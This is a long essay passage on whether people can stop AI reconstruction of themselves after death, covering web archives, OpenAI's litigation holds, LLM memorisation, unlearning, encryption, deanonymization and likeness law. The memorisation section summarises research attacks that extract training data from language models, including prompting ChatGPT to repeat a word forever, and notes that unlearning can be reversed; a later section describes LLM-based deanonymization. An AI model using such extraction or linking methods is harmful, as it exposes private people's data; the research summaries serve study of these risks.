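Web archives are a more common problem. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 release alone contains 2.16 billion pages. AI companies have used the archive heavily. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, claims Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

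The New York Times and a group of Danish publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their articles from its archive, and it agreed. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that the articles were still there. Its reporter found that Common Crawl's public search tool showed "no captures" for sites whose pages remained in the archive, and that nobody appeared to have modified the content files since 2016.

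In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta (2025), denied that his organisation had lied to publishers. But his explanation confirms that what it calls removal leaves the old files unchanged. He says Common Crawl can't edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected pages out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public tools. Someone who downloads the old files directly still gets the pages.

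Common Crawl could presumably write new versions of the files without those pages, at considerable expense, so the obstacles are mainly cost and policy. In June 2026 a trade body for American publishers sent a letter demanding deletion. Tobitt reports the trade body's complaint that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said after long delays that the technical work cost too much. If the New York Times can't get its articles out of the archive, one woman has little chance of removing a tribute to her father. Even a full rewrite would leave the copies that AI companies and researchers have already downloaded.

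Still, much of the web disappears without anyone asking. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. Archives hold some of those pages, but they are losing access to new ones. Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that now limit what the Internet Archive can copy, according to Techdirt's *internet archive* coverage. The largest publishers to do so were worried about AI companies taking their articles from the archive. Someone who relies on neglect to erase her old posts can't choose which ones disappear.

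### When a court forbids deletion

A company may be unable to delete a record even when it wants to. This happened to OpenAI in the New York Times lawsuit. The newspapers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, while OpenAI was erasing chats that users had deleted.

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January 2025 she had refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, and had asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She issued the order after OpenAI still hadn't said by May whether it would.

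According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to people with free and ordinary paid accounts, and to many businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It didn't apply to large organisations on the Enterprise plan, universities on the Edu plan, or businesses with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Only the last group was also protected from later orders, because OpenAI kept no records for them.

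The newspapers and OpenAI later agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to delete new data normally from September 26, 2025, except for accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It may therefore still have a copy of a conversation about depression that a man in Ohio deleted in July 2025, though it should not have one if a user in Paris had deleted it. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

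The newspapers have also obtained chats that users never deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. In January 2026, a district judge upheld the order to hand them over. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang thought three safeguards dealt with the privacy concerns: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the newspapers could do with the chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

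The dispute has since turned to whether OpenAI deleted too much. Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that the newspapers accuse the company of destroying millions of chat histories. OpenAI calls the allegations false and in August asked the court to reject the sanctions, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. Whoever is right, other companies will notice that deleting data can land them in court, while users will usually never find out if a company keeps their data too long.

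### What a trained model remembers

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model doesn't store its training set as files, but it can reproduce a passage that had enough influence on the weights, which researchers call memorisation.

To test for it, a researcher gives the model the start of a passage and works out the probability that it would continue word for word. For a continuation of 50 tokens, this is

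P(exact continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The model has to be very sure of every token. Even if it gives each one 98.6%, it will recite the whole passage only about half the time. With this method, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta has released publicly, had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. It had not memorised most of the other books they tested.

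An attacker can also extract text without knowing it in advance. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate hundreds of thousands of passages, and picked out those to which it assigned unusually high probability. Of the 1,800 they checked, 604 came word for word from the training data, including one person's name, address and phone number. Two years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced training data instead. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries.

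But a model can memorise only a small part of what it reads. John X. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models can store about 3.6 bits for each weight. If that holds for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, then

70 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

English carries about 1 bit per character, or 4 to 5 bits per token, so the model has room for less than half a percent of the text. The estimate comes from much smaller models, so it is only a rough guide. Models are most likely to memorise passages that appear many times in the training data. A much-copied obituary might survive in the weights, but a tribute on a single web page probably won't.

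A trained model is a poor record of most people's lives. Someone trying to reconstruct a person would find it more useful as a general model of what people are like.

Machine unlearning aims to remove particular data from a trained model. Van Kempen and colleagues want companies to offer this for the dead, as part of a right to have both their data and its influence on models removed. The reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights so that the model is less likely to produce the unwanted text.

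These cheaper methods often hide information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them in a 2025 study. Models treated with methods designed to keep them useful still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to make a model run on a smaller computer. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid many of the changes.

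Another group, led by Bruce Lee, got better results in 2025 by training a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had gone through unlearning. The copy learned to reproduce that version's outputs but picked up little of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. In the group's tests, this method resisted attempts to recover the knowledge about as well as full retraining did, and used 60 to 80% as much computing power. That much computation might be justified to remove instructions for making a weapon, but a company is unlikely to repeat the process each time someone asks it to remove a text message.

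Even full retraining can help to expose deleted data if the old model is still available. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker with the models from before and after the deletion can compare them to find out what changed. In some of their tests, this doubled the amount of deleted text they could extract.

Old models can remain available after their developers try to withdraw them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta got some of the links taken down, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. Developers now publish the weights of many models deliberately. They can remove a model from their own site, but people who have downloaded it can keep running it, and their copies still contain any sentences the model has memorised.

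### Encrypted messages that someone has kept

Encryption makes a copy unreadable without the key, but someone who recorded a woman's encrypted messages to her sister as they crossed the internet can store them until a better method of breaking the encryption comes along. Security researchers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Anderson expected something similar in his Eternity Service, where many users would choose encryption that became vulnerable over time.

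The most likely way to break this encryption is with a quantum computer. Apps usually scramble a message with a secret key, which the two phones agree on using public-key cryptography. The older public-key systems depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with under a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a widely used system called RSA-2048 in less than a week. In 2019 he had estimated 20 million qubits. Nobody is known to have built a machine with anywhere near a million.

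Encryption with a secret key resists quantum attacks much better. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit key still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any foreseeable machine. If the woman encrypted her laptop this way and then destroyed the key, a quantum computer probably wouldn't help anyone read it, and a guessable password would be a much bigger danger.

Signal added protection against quantum computers to its messaging app in 2023, and Apple did the same for iMessage in 2024. Neither change can protect messages that someone had already recorded.

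The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for when to worry. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to better encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z

In Mosca's test, x is the number of years that data must stay secret. For a bank card number, x might be five. Someone who fears revival centuries from now needs her messages to stay secret for as long as anyone could rebuild her, so x has no limit, and any encryption that someone eventually breaks will fail the test.

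A one-time pad would still protect her. It combines a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so no amount of computing power helps. Destroying every copy of the key would destroy the message in Merkle's sense, because nobody could recover it even in principle. But both people have to exchange a lot of key material safely in advance, and almost nobody does this.

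It is unclear how much of an ordinary person's traffic anyone has kept. Rules leaked in 2013 allowed the US National Security Agency to keep encrypted communications while it tried to break the encryption. Storing everything would be expensive, and a spy agency has little interest in two sisters' messages. For most people, the unencrypted copies on other people's devices are a more serious problem.

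### What other people's records give away

Even if the woman deletes everything she ever wrote, her friends' posts may still show roughly how she talked. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017; final version 2019) examined more than 30 million Twitter posts. For each of 927 users, they also collected the posts of the 15 people that user mentioned most. They measured how much uncertainty about a user's next word remained given earlier posts, and used this to calculate the highest accuracy any prediction method could reach.

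Predictions about a user based on the posts of eight or nine contacts were about as accurate as those based on the user's own past posts. The researchers estimated that with more contacts, predictions could reach 95% of the highest possible accuracy without using anything the user had posted. They concluded that a company could in principle profile a person who had never joined the network.

This is a limit on what a perfect method could do, and Bagrow and colleagues didn't build such a method. Predicting words is also easier than it sounds, because you can learn ordinary English from anyone's posts, and friends tend to discuss the same football match on the same evening. A builder could learn from her friends' posts what her circle talked about and how, but not what she thought when alone or anything she had told nobody.

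Relatives give away more exact information through their DNA. In 2018 American police identified Joseph DeAngelo, a serial killer they had hunted for decades, by uploading crime-scene DNA to a genealogy website and finding his distant cousins. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that year that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for around 60% of Americans of European descent. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, whom most people couldn't name. A database covering only 2% of a population would contain a relative at least that close for almost everyone in that population.

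Finding a cousin helps identify an anonymous sample. Rebuilding a dead person's genome without a sample is much harder, but scientists have done part of it. Hans Jonatan was born into slavery in the Caribbean in 1784, escaped to Iceland and died there in 1827. In 2018, researchers at the Icelandic company deCODE used DNA from 182 of his descendants to reconstruct about 38% of the genome he inherited from his mother. He was an unusually easy case, because his mother's African ancestry stood out in Iceland, which also has excellent family records. But the woman can't stop her relatives from taking DNA tests, which they could do for generations after her death.

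Anonymous writing may matter more, because people often say things under a false name that they would never tell their families. Deleting an account can leave this writing online. Reddit, for example, removes the username when someone closes an account but leaves the posts unless the person deleted them first.

AI can now link such posts to the people who wrote them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads everything an account has posted and notes clues about the writer, such as a job, a city or a sick dog. The system then searches for other profiles with similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any of them is the same person. In one test, the system matched users of the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. When it was set so that 90% of the matches it claimed were right, it found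 up to 68% of the people it was looking for, while the best older method found almost none.

Real anonymous users may be harder to identify than the people in the study. To check their answers, the researchers needed people whose identity they already knew, such as those who had linked their own accounts. People who do that are probably less careful than people with a secret. But the system used only models and tools that anyone can get, and later ones will be better. The researchers also doubt that AI companies can block this kind of use, because each step looks like harmless summarising or searching.

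The same experiments cast doubt on removing names as a safeguard. The researchers used web searches to identify some participants in interviews that Anthropic had published without names. A court order also protects the 20 million ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case. Removing names alone may not be enough to protect those users, since people tell chatbots a lot about themselves.

A builder who can link accounts can put a woman's anonymous posts about her marriage next to the cheerful ones under her own name. All of these posts were already public, but together they reveal far more about her than either set does alone.

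### Would false traces help?

Someone who can't delete the true records could try to hide them among false ones. A browser extension called TrackMeNot does this for web searches by sending invented queries alongside the real ones. The person could also post about holidays they never took or keep a fictional diary.

In the inverse problem described earlier, a false trace protects a person if it makes the wrong mind seem to explain the evidence better than hers does. But the builder can also consider that she may have been lying. Suppose she leaves 10,000 real messages and 10,000 fake ones. If the builder has a test that keeps 95% of the real messages and rejects 90% of the fakes, 9,500 real messages and 1,000 fakes remain, so the record is about 90% real. In 2010, researchers tested TrackMeNot with a simple program that recognised around half of the real queries and almost never mistook a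 fake one for real. Today's AI can write far better fakes, but the builder would have a future AI to detect them.

False records that a person creates about herself also have to agree with the records that other people hold. Bank statements, phone locations and a brother's photo of her at home that week would expose an invented holiday in Peru. Lies about things nobody else could check, such as what she felt or believed, would be the hardest to detect, but if she tells enough of them she also deceives her friends. Her choice of lies might also reveal something about her.

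Having an AI write her emails might work better, and many people already do this for other reasons. The record would contain much less of her, and a builder would have no fake to detect. But the company that runs the AI may keep her requests to it, which would reveal more about her than the emails.

False traces also carry a risk that deletion doesn't. A builder who would have given up on a thin record may go ahead if there is plenty of convincing false material. If the person who leaves false traces fears for whoever wakes up, and not only for herself, they could make things worse.

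### Who can still become hard to reconstruct?

An 85-year-old man who never used social media, kept his letters in one drawer and has outlived most of his friends can still destroy most of the written record of his thoughts in an afternoon. His bank and his doctor have files on him, but these contain little about what he thought. What other people remember about him will be lost as they die, unless somebody writes it down.

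A novelist, a politician or someone who has posted every day for 20 years can't prevent a hostile revival by deleting their data, because too many people have copies of what they said, and the copies include a large sample of how they think. They can still protect particular secrets if they never wrote them down or told anyone.

Young people have more control over future records of their lives than over those that already exist. A 20-year-old who talks in person about what matters most to her, and uses apps that store little, will leave a much thinner record of her adult life than her friends will. But her parents may have posted photos and stories about her since she was born, and her friends will go on writing about her.

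Most adults are somewhere in between. A builder could probably recover their temperament from messages that other people will keep, and their genome from their relatives. Deletion would help them most with the records that only they have, such as diaries, drafts and notes to themselves. These are the easiest to destroy, and they hold the memories and private thoughts that a builder would be least able to find elsewhere.

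## Can a do-not-reconstruct wish be made legally binding?

Someone who can't erase every copy of her records can still write a do-not-reconstruct directive in a few minutes, forbidding people to build a model from them. In most countries, ignoring the directive is legal. The legal protection that does exist was mostly designed for estates that want to license a famous person's likeness.

### Why a will is not enough

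A will gives away the dead person's property and appoints executors to see that the right people get it. If an executor disobeys the will, a beneficiary can go to court. But a will creates no duties for strangers. Suppose a woman's will clearly forbids anyone to build a bot of her, and a man who never met her builds one from ten years of her public posts. The will gives her executor no claim against him.

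A will may do little to stop relatives either. Courts often treat a sentence such as "I would hate anyone to make a bot of me" as a wish that the executor is free to ignore, much as English law treats a wish for cremation. Someone with a legal interest in the estate also has to complain before a court will act. If the dead woman's son is the executor, inherits everything and wants the bot, there may be nobody who can stop him.

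British law offers little else to rely on. Howell Jones (2026), a firm of solicitors, notes that UK data protection law does not cover information about a dead person. The firm says that when a business uses a dead person's likeness without permission, there may be a remedy in passing off, a claim against someone who trades on another's reputation. A film star's estate might win such a case, but a retired teacher's probably wouldn't, because the teacher had no commercial reputation to exploit.

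### The "do not bot me" clause

In 2023 the legal scholars Marisa McVey, Edina Harbinja and Lilian Edwards proposed filling this gap with a legally binding "Do not bot me" clause in people's wills and contracts, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Academics propose anti-"ghostbot" clauses for wills* (2023). A searchable worldwide database would record these requests.

If a woman's agreement with her email provider contained the clause and the provider later sold her messages to a bot maker, her executor could sue the provider for breaking the agreement. A will couldn't give the executor that claim. The bot maker would have signed nothing, so the executor would usually have no contract claim against it. Customers also can't add clauses to an email company's standard terms, so companies would have to offer the clause themselves or legislators would have to require it.

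The database would help companies that want to respect people's wishes but have no way of knowing what a stranger wrote in her will. To be useful, it would have to distinguish one Margaret Smith from thousands of others, and someone would have to check that she made the entry herself. But the database alone wouldn't legally oblige companies to consult it. America's Do Not Call list affects telemarketers because the government can fine those who ignore it.

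Organ donation law is a closer model. Most American states have adopted the 2006 version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets a person sign a refusal to donate. Unless she revokes it, her relatives cannot donate her organs after she dies. A legislature could give a refusal of reconstruction the same force. Such a refusal would be harder to enforce, because anyone with a laptop and some old messages can make a simple bot, whereas transplants take place in a limited number of hospitals.

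### What a person can draft now

Howell Jones advises people to include their digital wishes in their estate plans so that relatives do not have to guess them. ElderLawAnswers, an American legal information site, also recommends asking a lawyer to update an estate plan for AI, but warns that nobody can be sure of preventing their own "AI resurrection".

A lawyer can still make an unwanted bot less likely. Under the American rules on digital accounts described earlier, a woman can keep her executor out of her private messages by refusing consent in her will and in each platform's settings. She can also leave the copyright in her letters and emails to a friend who agrees with her. She normally owns that copyright even when someone else owns the paper or the inbox, and in Europe and the United States it generally lasts 70 years after her death. The friend could object if a company copied the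 letters to train a bot, although courts are still deciding when such copying is lawful.

She might make a gift conditional, such as leaving her son her house only if he never builds a bot of her. The will should then say who gets the house if he breaks the condition, because that person has a reason to enforce it. It also has to define a bot. Otherwise, if the son pasted some of her letters into a chatbot and asked what she would have thought of his new job, a court would have to decide whether that counts. She may be happy for him to have a program that finds exact quotations, like Kurzweil's chatbot of his father, but not one that composes new sentences in her name.

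Where the law recognises a right of publicity, people can control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and can leave that right to someone who will refuse requests. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left his to a charity and barred its use for 25 years. This gave the charity control over advertisements and licensed products. It did not stop strangers from making AI videos of him, and in October 2025 his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending them to her.

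### How existing laws compare

Laws on likeness can impose duties on strangers, which a will can't. How much they would help someone who has refused reconstruction depends on whom they cover, which uses they restrict, how long they last, who may sue, and whether the dead person's refusal overrides her heirs' wishes.

| Law | Who it covers | Which uses | How long after death | Who may sue | Does her refusal override the heirs? |
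|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, including AB 1836 | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died | Realistic replicas in films, shows and recordings; advertising and merchandise | 70 years | Whoever owns the rights | Only if she leaves the rights to someone who will refuse |
| New York | Professional performers and people with a commercially valuable likeness, if they lived in New York when they died | Replicas of performers in productions and live music; advertising and merchandise | 40 years | Whoever owns the rights | Only if she leaves the rights to someone who will refuse |
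| Denmark, bill L 49 | Everyone | Sharing realistic imitations with the public | 50 years | The person imitated; the draft section does not say who can sue after death | The draft section leaves this open |
| US NO FAKES Act, a bill | Everyone | Publishing realistic replicas; selling tools made mainly to produce unauthorised ones | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Whoever owns the right | Only if she leaves the right to someone who will refuse |
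| China | Everyone | Violations of the dead person's name, portrait, reputation, honour or privacy | No fixed term | Spouse, children and parents, or other close relatives if there are none | Not clearly for likeness; partly for data |

Under California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead personality in a film or recording without consent owes the owner of the rights at least $10,000, with exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and similar work. If the dead person did not leave the rights to anyone, they pass to close family, and the owners of more than half the rights can consent. Two of a singer's three children could therefore license a replica over the third's objections, even if all three knew their mother hated the idea.

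Under New York's 2021 rules, a studio could at first avoid liability for a replica by clearly stating that nobody had authorised it. In December 2025 the state strengthened the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors. Both states focus on people whose likeness is worth money, so a village baker would probably not qualify in either. According to Arndt's *Digital Resurrection* (2026), some American states protect publicity rights for decades after death and others don't protect them after death at all, so the outcome may depend on where an estate brings its claim.

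Under such laws, an estate can consent to a replica of someone who has died. The film *As Deep as the Grave* features an AI replica of the actor Val Kilmer, who died in April 2025, for more than an hour. ElderLawAnswers reports that his estate agreed and that his family says he would have wanted to take part. He had also authorised an AI reconstruction of his voice for an earlier film. But an estate's consent would be just as valid for another actor who had told his friends he never wanted a replica and had left no instructions about his rights.

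Denmark is considering broader protection. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*, the government introduced bill L 49 on October 8, 2026, and parliament gave it a first reading on October 22. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reports that the bill then went to a committee and had not yet passed. The government wants it to take effect in January 2027. The first draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, had a planned start date of March 2026, and a later draft moved it to July 2026.

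The bill would protect ordinary people as well as celebrities. Anyone who shares a realistic imitation would have to show that they had consent, and victims could seek compensation or a court order to have it removed. The bill would not stop someone from making an imitation and keeping it private.

The later draft, translated as *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, requires the consent "of the person being imitated". Read literally, this would bar anyone from sharing an imitation of a dead woman for 50 years after her death unless she had agreed to it while alive. But the section does not specify whether her heirs can consent on her behalf, and if they can, her refusal may have little effect. According to the draft's notes, disclosing private messages or pictures without justification is already a crime in Denmark, even when they concern a dead person.

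In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the current version in April 2025. In July 2026 Arndt still described a federal right as a proposal. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

For people who don't want to be imitated, the bill's protection would probably end ten years after death. The owner of the right can extend it beyond that only by showing recent authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. A studio that keeps licensing a dead star could renew its right for decades, but the family of a woman who wanted to be left alone would probably have no such use to show.

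China's Civil Code has protected the name, portrait, reputation, honour and privacy of the dead since 2021. It allows close relatives, such as Qiao Renliang's parents, to sue. But it does little for a man whose children want a bot he would have hated, because they would have to bring the case. Protection also ends in practice when no close relative is left. A separate law on personal information lets relatives access or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless that person arranged otherwise. This gives a refusal some force, but the law covers access to data rather than the right to build a bot.

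The Californian, Danish and federal American rules on replicas all concern how a person looks or sounds. They generally wouldn't cover a bot that answers in text with a dead woman's opinions and turns of phrase, or a model that predicts her choices. ElderLawAnswers also notes that American laws are much less clear about private uses, such as a daughter building a bot from her father's emails. Someone who rebuilt a mind in secret, without showing anyone its face or voice, could cause the suffering that people fear from hostile revival without breaking the rules on replicas.

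### What should silence mean?

Most people will probably die without saying whether anyone may reconstruct them, so lawmakers have to choose a default rule. An opt-out rule lets others make a bot of someone unless that person refused, while an opt-in rule requires the person's consent.

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki tested how much consent matters to the public. De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) describes the study, which appeared in one of the publisher's journals, but does not give the number of participants. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car crash and a company that offered to make a digital version of her. They were randomly assigned to read either that she had consented or that she had not. They then rated on a five-point scale how socially acceptable it would be to go ahead.

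When she had consented, 58% found it acceptable, compared with 3% when she had refused. The average rating was about two points higher with consent, a very large difference on a scale of one to five. Because each person read a randomly assigned version, the difference in her wishes probably caused the difference in the answers.

About 40% of participants found no kind of digital resurrection socially acceptable, even with the person's consent, and 59% opposed being digitally resurrected themselves. Iwasaki suggests that, besides consent, people have ethical concerns about life and death and a general unease about new technology.

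He argues that an opt-in rule could protect the rights of the dead, and his figures give this some support. Suppose 100 people have the same mix of views as his participants and none of them leaves an instruction. An opt-out rule would allow bots of the 59 who objected. An opt-in rule would block bots of the other 41, some of whom may have been undecided. Those who wanted a bot could prevent this by signing a form, while the larger group who objected would not have to do anything.

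The survey is weaker evidence about silence than about refusal, because participants did not judge a case in which the woman had never mentioned the subject. They also read about friends making the decision, and people might be more forgiving if a child wanted to hear a dead parent again. The survey was done in one country, when few people had used such a bot.

An opt-in rule would protect most people better than a registry of refusals, since it would cover those who never heard of the registry. It would need a strict definition of consent, or companies would put the necessary sentence in their terms of service. In France, accepting a company's terms of service already doesn't count as consent for specific directives about a dead person's data, and lawmakers could apply the same rule to bots that imitate the dead.

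Iwasaki recommends that people with strong preferences write them down even without a clear law. Family and friends will then know what they wanted, and courts may take the document into account if the law improves later.

### The Pelkey avatar

Courts can restrict an imitation of a dead person without deciding what that person wanted. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother addressed the judge and Horcasitas in words she had written.

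The avatar said that it was an AI recreation and that it believed in forgiveness. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI", and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

At a Harvard event described in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026), Wales later said that she had deliberately not made the avatar forgive Horcasitas, because she did not know whether her brother would have. The judge had apparently taken the avatar's statement of a general belief in forgiveness to mean that Pelkey forgave his killer. Although Wales had tried hard to keep her own anger out of the script, the video still led someone to attribute to Pelkey a decision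 that nobody knew he would have made.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Victims' families have a right to speak at sentencing, but the defendant still has a right to due process, and the information a judge relies on must be reasonably reliable, according to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. The court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but objected to the AI footage because it came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister", as CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports. The judges added that no disclaimer could fix this.

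The family's lawyer and the prosecutors had argued that the avatar represented Pelkey's character accurately. Wales told CBS News that she had only wanted to make her brother human to the judge, and asked where the victim's rights were. Prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), so the ruling may not be final.

The decision protects Horcasitas, and it did not depend on whether Pelkey would have agreed to the avatar. Even his written consent would not have made the avatar reliable, because his sister would still have had to guess what he would say about his own death. A written refusal might have persuaded her not to make the video, but the court's reasoning gives the dead no general right to refuse. It would not apply to a similar avatar played at a family birthday party, because no defendant's sentence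 would be at stake.

### Objections to a binding refusal

The main legal objection to binding do-not-reconstruct wishes is that they could restrict free expression. Arndt notes that American courts often give films extra protection under the First Amendment, and may ask whether a work has transformed someone's likeness into something new. Filmmakers have long used archive footage and actors who impersonate real people, and critics of new legislation fear that rigid rules would stifle such work. A politician could also leave a refusal to stop anyone from mocking him after his death.

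Lawmakers can answer much of this with exceptions. California exempts satire and documentaries, and an actor can still play a dead politician without making a digital replica of him. The Danish bill exempts satire too, unless it is misinformation that seriously endangers someone else's rights or important interests. Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* warns that powerful people who dislike mockery could test that exception. Courts would have to decide case by case which satire is exempt, and the cost of defending a lawsuit might deter some satirists who would have won.

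A ban on private bots is harder to justify. If a son uses his mother's letters to build a bot that only he talks to, a ban would restrict what he does at home with letters he owns. He could legally write a story in which she gives him advice, and a text bot may not seem very different. The case for a ban is stronger if he publishes the bot or sells access to it, since other people may then mistake its words for hers. It would be much stronger if the reconstruction were conscious. Parents have no right to hurt a child just because they do it in private, and freedom of expression would be an equally poor defence for torturing a mind on a home computer.

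Mourners have interests too. ElderLawAnswers retells the story of a woman who built a "Dadbot" with ChatGPT and voice software, argued with it during a two-hour conversation, and found it surprisingly hard to say goodbye. Some people find such conversations comforting. If the dead have no interests left, as Partridge argued, it seems cruel to deny a grieving daughter this comfort for the sake of someone who can no longer be upset.

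The law can put a dead person's refusal ahead of stronger interests than a mourner's wish for a reconstruction, as it does when someone has refused to donate an organ that could save a life. A daughter whose father refused reconstruction still has his letters, photos and voice recordings. If one sister wants a bot of their mother and another dreads hearing about it, following the mother's decision seems fairer than leaving the choice to whichever sister has the files. A directive could help by allowing limited uses, such as a bot that only quotes the mother and that the family switches off after a year.

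Another objection is that the dead should not rule the living. Many legal systems limit how long people can control property after they die, so that the dead can't tie up land and money the living need. English law, for example, traditionally required interests in a trust to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. A person's refusal to be imitated restricts the living much less. Nobody needs a model of a particular dead person to have a home or earn an income, although historians might eventually learn something from one.

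Time limits are the usual compromise. They work fairly well against imitation bots, because most of the people who knew the dead person will have died within 70 years, but very badly against hostile revival. If a woman with a commercially valuable likeness died in 2030, a federal right under the NO FAKES Act could end in 2040, and protection would end in 2070 in New York, 2080 in Denmark and 2100 in California. Conscious reconstruction, if it ever becomes possible, may well come after all of these dates, so a directive meant to prevent it would need a law with no time limit.

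## Would such a wish be obeyed, and could it backfire?

The law rarely enforces a do-not-reconstruct directive, so whether it works usually depends on relatives, companies and model builders choosing to respect it. People have long left similar instructions about their private papers, with mixed results.

### Kafka's two notes

After Franz Kafka died in 1924, his friend Max Brod found two undated notes addressed to him in Kafka's desk. Literary Hub's excerpt from Benjamin Balint's book *Kafka's Last Trial* reproduces both. In one, Kafka asked Brod to burn his notebooks, manuscripts and letters unread, and to beg other people for anything of his that they had. He wanted anyone who wouldn't hand over letters to at least burn them. In the other, he listed six works that could stand and asked Brod to burn everything else as soon as possible.

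Brod ignored Kafka's instruction to destroy his papers and published them, including the unfinished novel *The Trial*. Kafka's father had signed a contract giving Brod the right to publish them. Brod later said that he had told Kafka he would refuse, and that Kafka should have chosen another executor if he was completely determined to have the papers destroyed. Brod also wrote a novel with a character based on Kafka, because he wanted "to bring him to life for myself".

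In the last months of Kafka's life, his partner Dora Diamant burned some of his papers in front of him at his request. He could watch her do it, but he had no way to check on Brod. The person asked to destroy records is also often the one who most wants to keep them. Brod treasured Kafka's writing, and a son may feel the same about his mother's voice messages.

Kafka's executor ignored his wish to have his papers burned, but this doesn't show that people usually disobey such wishes. We know about Kafka's wish because the papers survived and made him famous. The public rarely hears about it when an executor burns an unknown woman's diaries. Terry Pratchett's manager did destroy his hard drive, as Pratchett had wished.

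### What the services tell the public

A company that builds imitation bots may be willing to respect a refusal, but it has to know about the refusal first. Shi and DiFranzo examined how much 93 services disclose about this. They called information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too general for a reader to tell what would happen.

| Information coded as thin | All 93 services | The 53 services for dead people |
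|---|---|---|
| Who consented or had authority | 82 | 51 |
| How to object and get a remedy | 82 | 49 |
| How to delete or export the data | 77 | 45 |

The other 40 were services for dead pets and general tools for copying a voice or personality.

Of the 93 services, 53 relied on the uploader's own word that they had authority over the person's likeness, and another 12 didn't make clear what they relied on. A son could therefore upload his mother's messages without anyone checking whether she had refused. If his sister objected, she would find a clear process for impersonation or takedown complaints at only 11 services. Another 52 had a general reporting route, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 showed no route.

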